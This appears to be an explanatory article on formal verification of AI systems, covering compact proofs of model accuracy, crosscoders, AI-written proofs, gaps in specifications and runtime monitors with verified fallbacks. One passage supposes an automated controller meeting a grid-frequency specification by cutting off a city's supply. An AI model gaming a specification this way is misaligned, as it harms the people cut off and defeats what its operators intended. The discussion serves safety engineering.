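Running every sequence takes about four million times as many calculations as the proof with three numbers, which loses less than five percentage points. Adding one more number to the input multiplies the calculations needed to run every sequence by at least 64, while those needed for the shorter proof grow only with the square of the input's length.

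The main obstacle, shown in the last row, is that an explanation never accounts for all of a model's weights. The rest look like noise, which usually has little effect, but a proof has to allow for the most damage they could do. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each change the output by 1, up or down. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 10, but a proof that can't exclude the worst case has to allow for 100.

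In a deep network, errors also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes this with a formula. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error after layer $l$, $K$ is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify an error, and $\delta$ is the new error in each layer, then

$$\varepsilon_l=K\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta$$

With $K=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 0.01 after one layer and about 41 after twelve.

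Another obstacle was that people had to write a separate proof for each model and task. The paper addresses this with a general method for turning any *crosscoder* into a proof. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in all layers of a model with a common set of features, ideally ones that people can interpret. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the resulting bound is informative for a single layer but vacuous for the model as a whole. One source of error is that several features affect the same unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the share of the strongest feature from 30% to 80%, but made its description of the model about 20% less accurate.

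Other researchers prove more limited statements:

- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a *circuit*, a part of a transformer that performs one task, makes the same decisions as a short program for a defined set of inputs. It expressly does not try to verify whole language models.
- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with larger, pretrained transformers. It tests whether an attention pattern that researchers have seen for one input also holds for all inputs close to it. Some parts that look alike on a single input turn out to behave differently nearby.

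In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still described proofs of accuracy and circuits with provable guarantees as work on small models.

A program can guarantee that the output of a language model of any size follows a given grammar by blocking every token that would break it. The output is then always, for instance, a correctly formed database query. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a shield. The guarantee covers the query's form but not its effects, so the query can still delete the wrong records.

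Even a tight bound from a compact proof would be a component property. It would bound the model's accuracy on inputs that are drawn at random from a known distribution and that each have a right answer. Chatbot users don't choose their prompts that way, and some look for prompts that make the chatbot fail. Many questions also have no agreed answer.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees required a great deal of highly specialised human labour, even for fairly simple properties of software. They hoped that AI would take over most of this labour, and for some kinds of mathematics it has, as ProofLoom shows.

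When proofs are easy to produce, it becomes practical to verify more software, reverify it after each change, and search for certificates that no person would find. But easier proving doesn't tighten a bound that is loose because of unexplained noise. Before an AI prover can show that a language model is 95% accurate, a person or an AI system has to learn enough about the model to make a short proof possible.

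AI provers also don't make the world model or the specification correct. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". In the grid example, an AI system could write the whole proof in minutes, but the guarantee also depends on the estimate that a 3 GW imbalance has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year. Thirty years of records without such an event would show, with 95% confidence, only that the annual chance is below about 1 in 10. The remaining support for the estimate has to come from engineering knowledge, such as how likely two power stations are to fail together, and collecting evidence for that takes as long as it did before.

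The specification also has a gap, because it limits the frequency but doesn't require the operator to supply anyone. If an AI system could also disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency perfectly steady by cutting off a city whenever demand rose, and prove that this controller meets the specification. An engineer would probably never propose such a design, but an automatic search could, because the specification permits it.

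People therefore have to examine specifications more carefully when AI does the rest. Part of ARIA's programme aims to help them with tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases that a specification allows. Such a tool could show the operator the blackout in the city, and the operator would then add a rule about supply, but there would still be no proof that the list of rules is complete.

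### Verifying the system around the model

In the *Singapore Consensus*, Song and colleagues list formal verification among the methods worth developing for AI systems, the software that contains them, and code written by AI. But they conclude that, with current models and methods, formal verification can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, published an agenda in October 2026 that accepts this limit and tries to work around it. *Foundation models* are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as language models and models that interpret images. Zheng and colleagues consider cars, drones and robots that contain them. They don't want to make the foundation model the part that everyone has to trust. Applied to the braking car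 from the beginning, their approach would look roughly like this:

1. The foundation model doesn't control the car. It turns camera images into an explicit list of objects, with their positions and the uncertainty of each.
2. A *contract* sets out what the rest of the system may rely on. For example, in clear weather the distance to an object is accurate to 0.5 m, and otherwise the model must report that it doesn't know.
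3. Engineers prove that the planner and the brakes avoid a collision as long as the model keeps to the contract.
4. Tests look for situations in which it doesn't, and the engineers revise the contract accordingly.
5. While the car drives, a monitor watches for violations. If it finds one, a simpler, verified controller takes over and stops the car.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning with a foundation model as one component. If engineers replace the model, they need new evidence that the replacement satisfies the contract, but they don't need a new proof for step 3.

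That evidence is still statistical. In the earlier example, fog made the vision network overestimate the distance by 3 m. The contract helps only if the new model detects the fog and marks the distance as unknown. If it outputs a wrong distance with high confidence, the planner uses it, and the monitor may have no better information. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the list of objects, and they call for guarding the list as a boundary instead of treating it as the truth. A second sensor, such as radar, would help if fog doesn't affect both sensors in the same way.

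The approach suits a system whose dangerous actions all pass through a few points that engineers can describe, such as the brakes of a car. Some dangerous actions by AI agents on computers also pass through such points. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance for AI security. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. One purpose of such verification would be to prevent an AI system from sending out data without permission, with blocking the connection as the verified fallback. A chatbot that advises a patient can fall back on refusing to answer, but refusing may be harmful if the patient needs urgent help.
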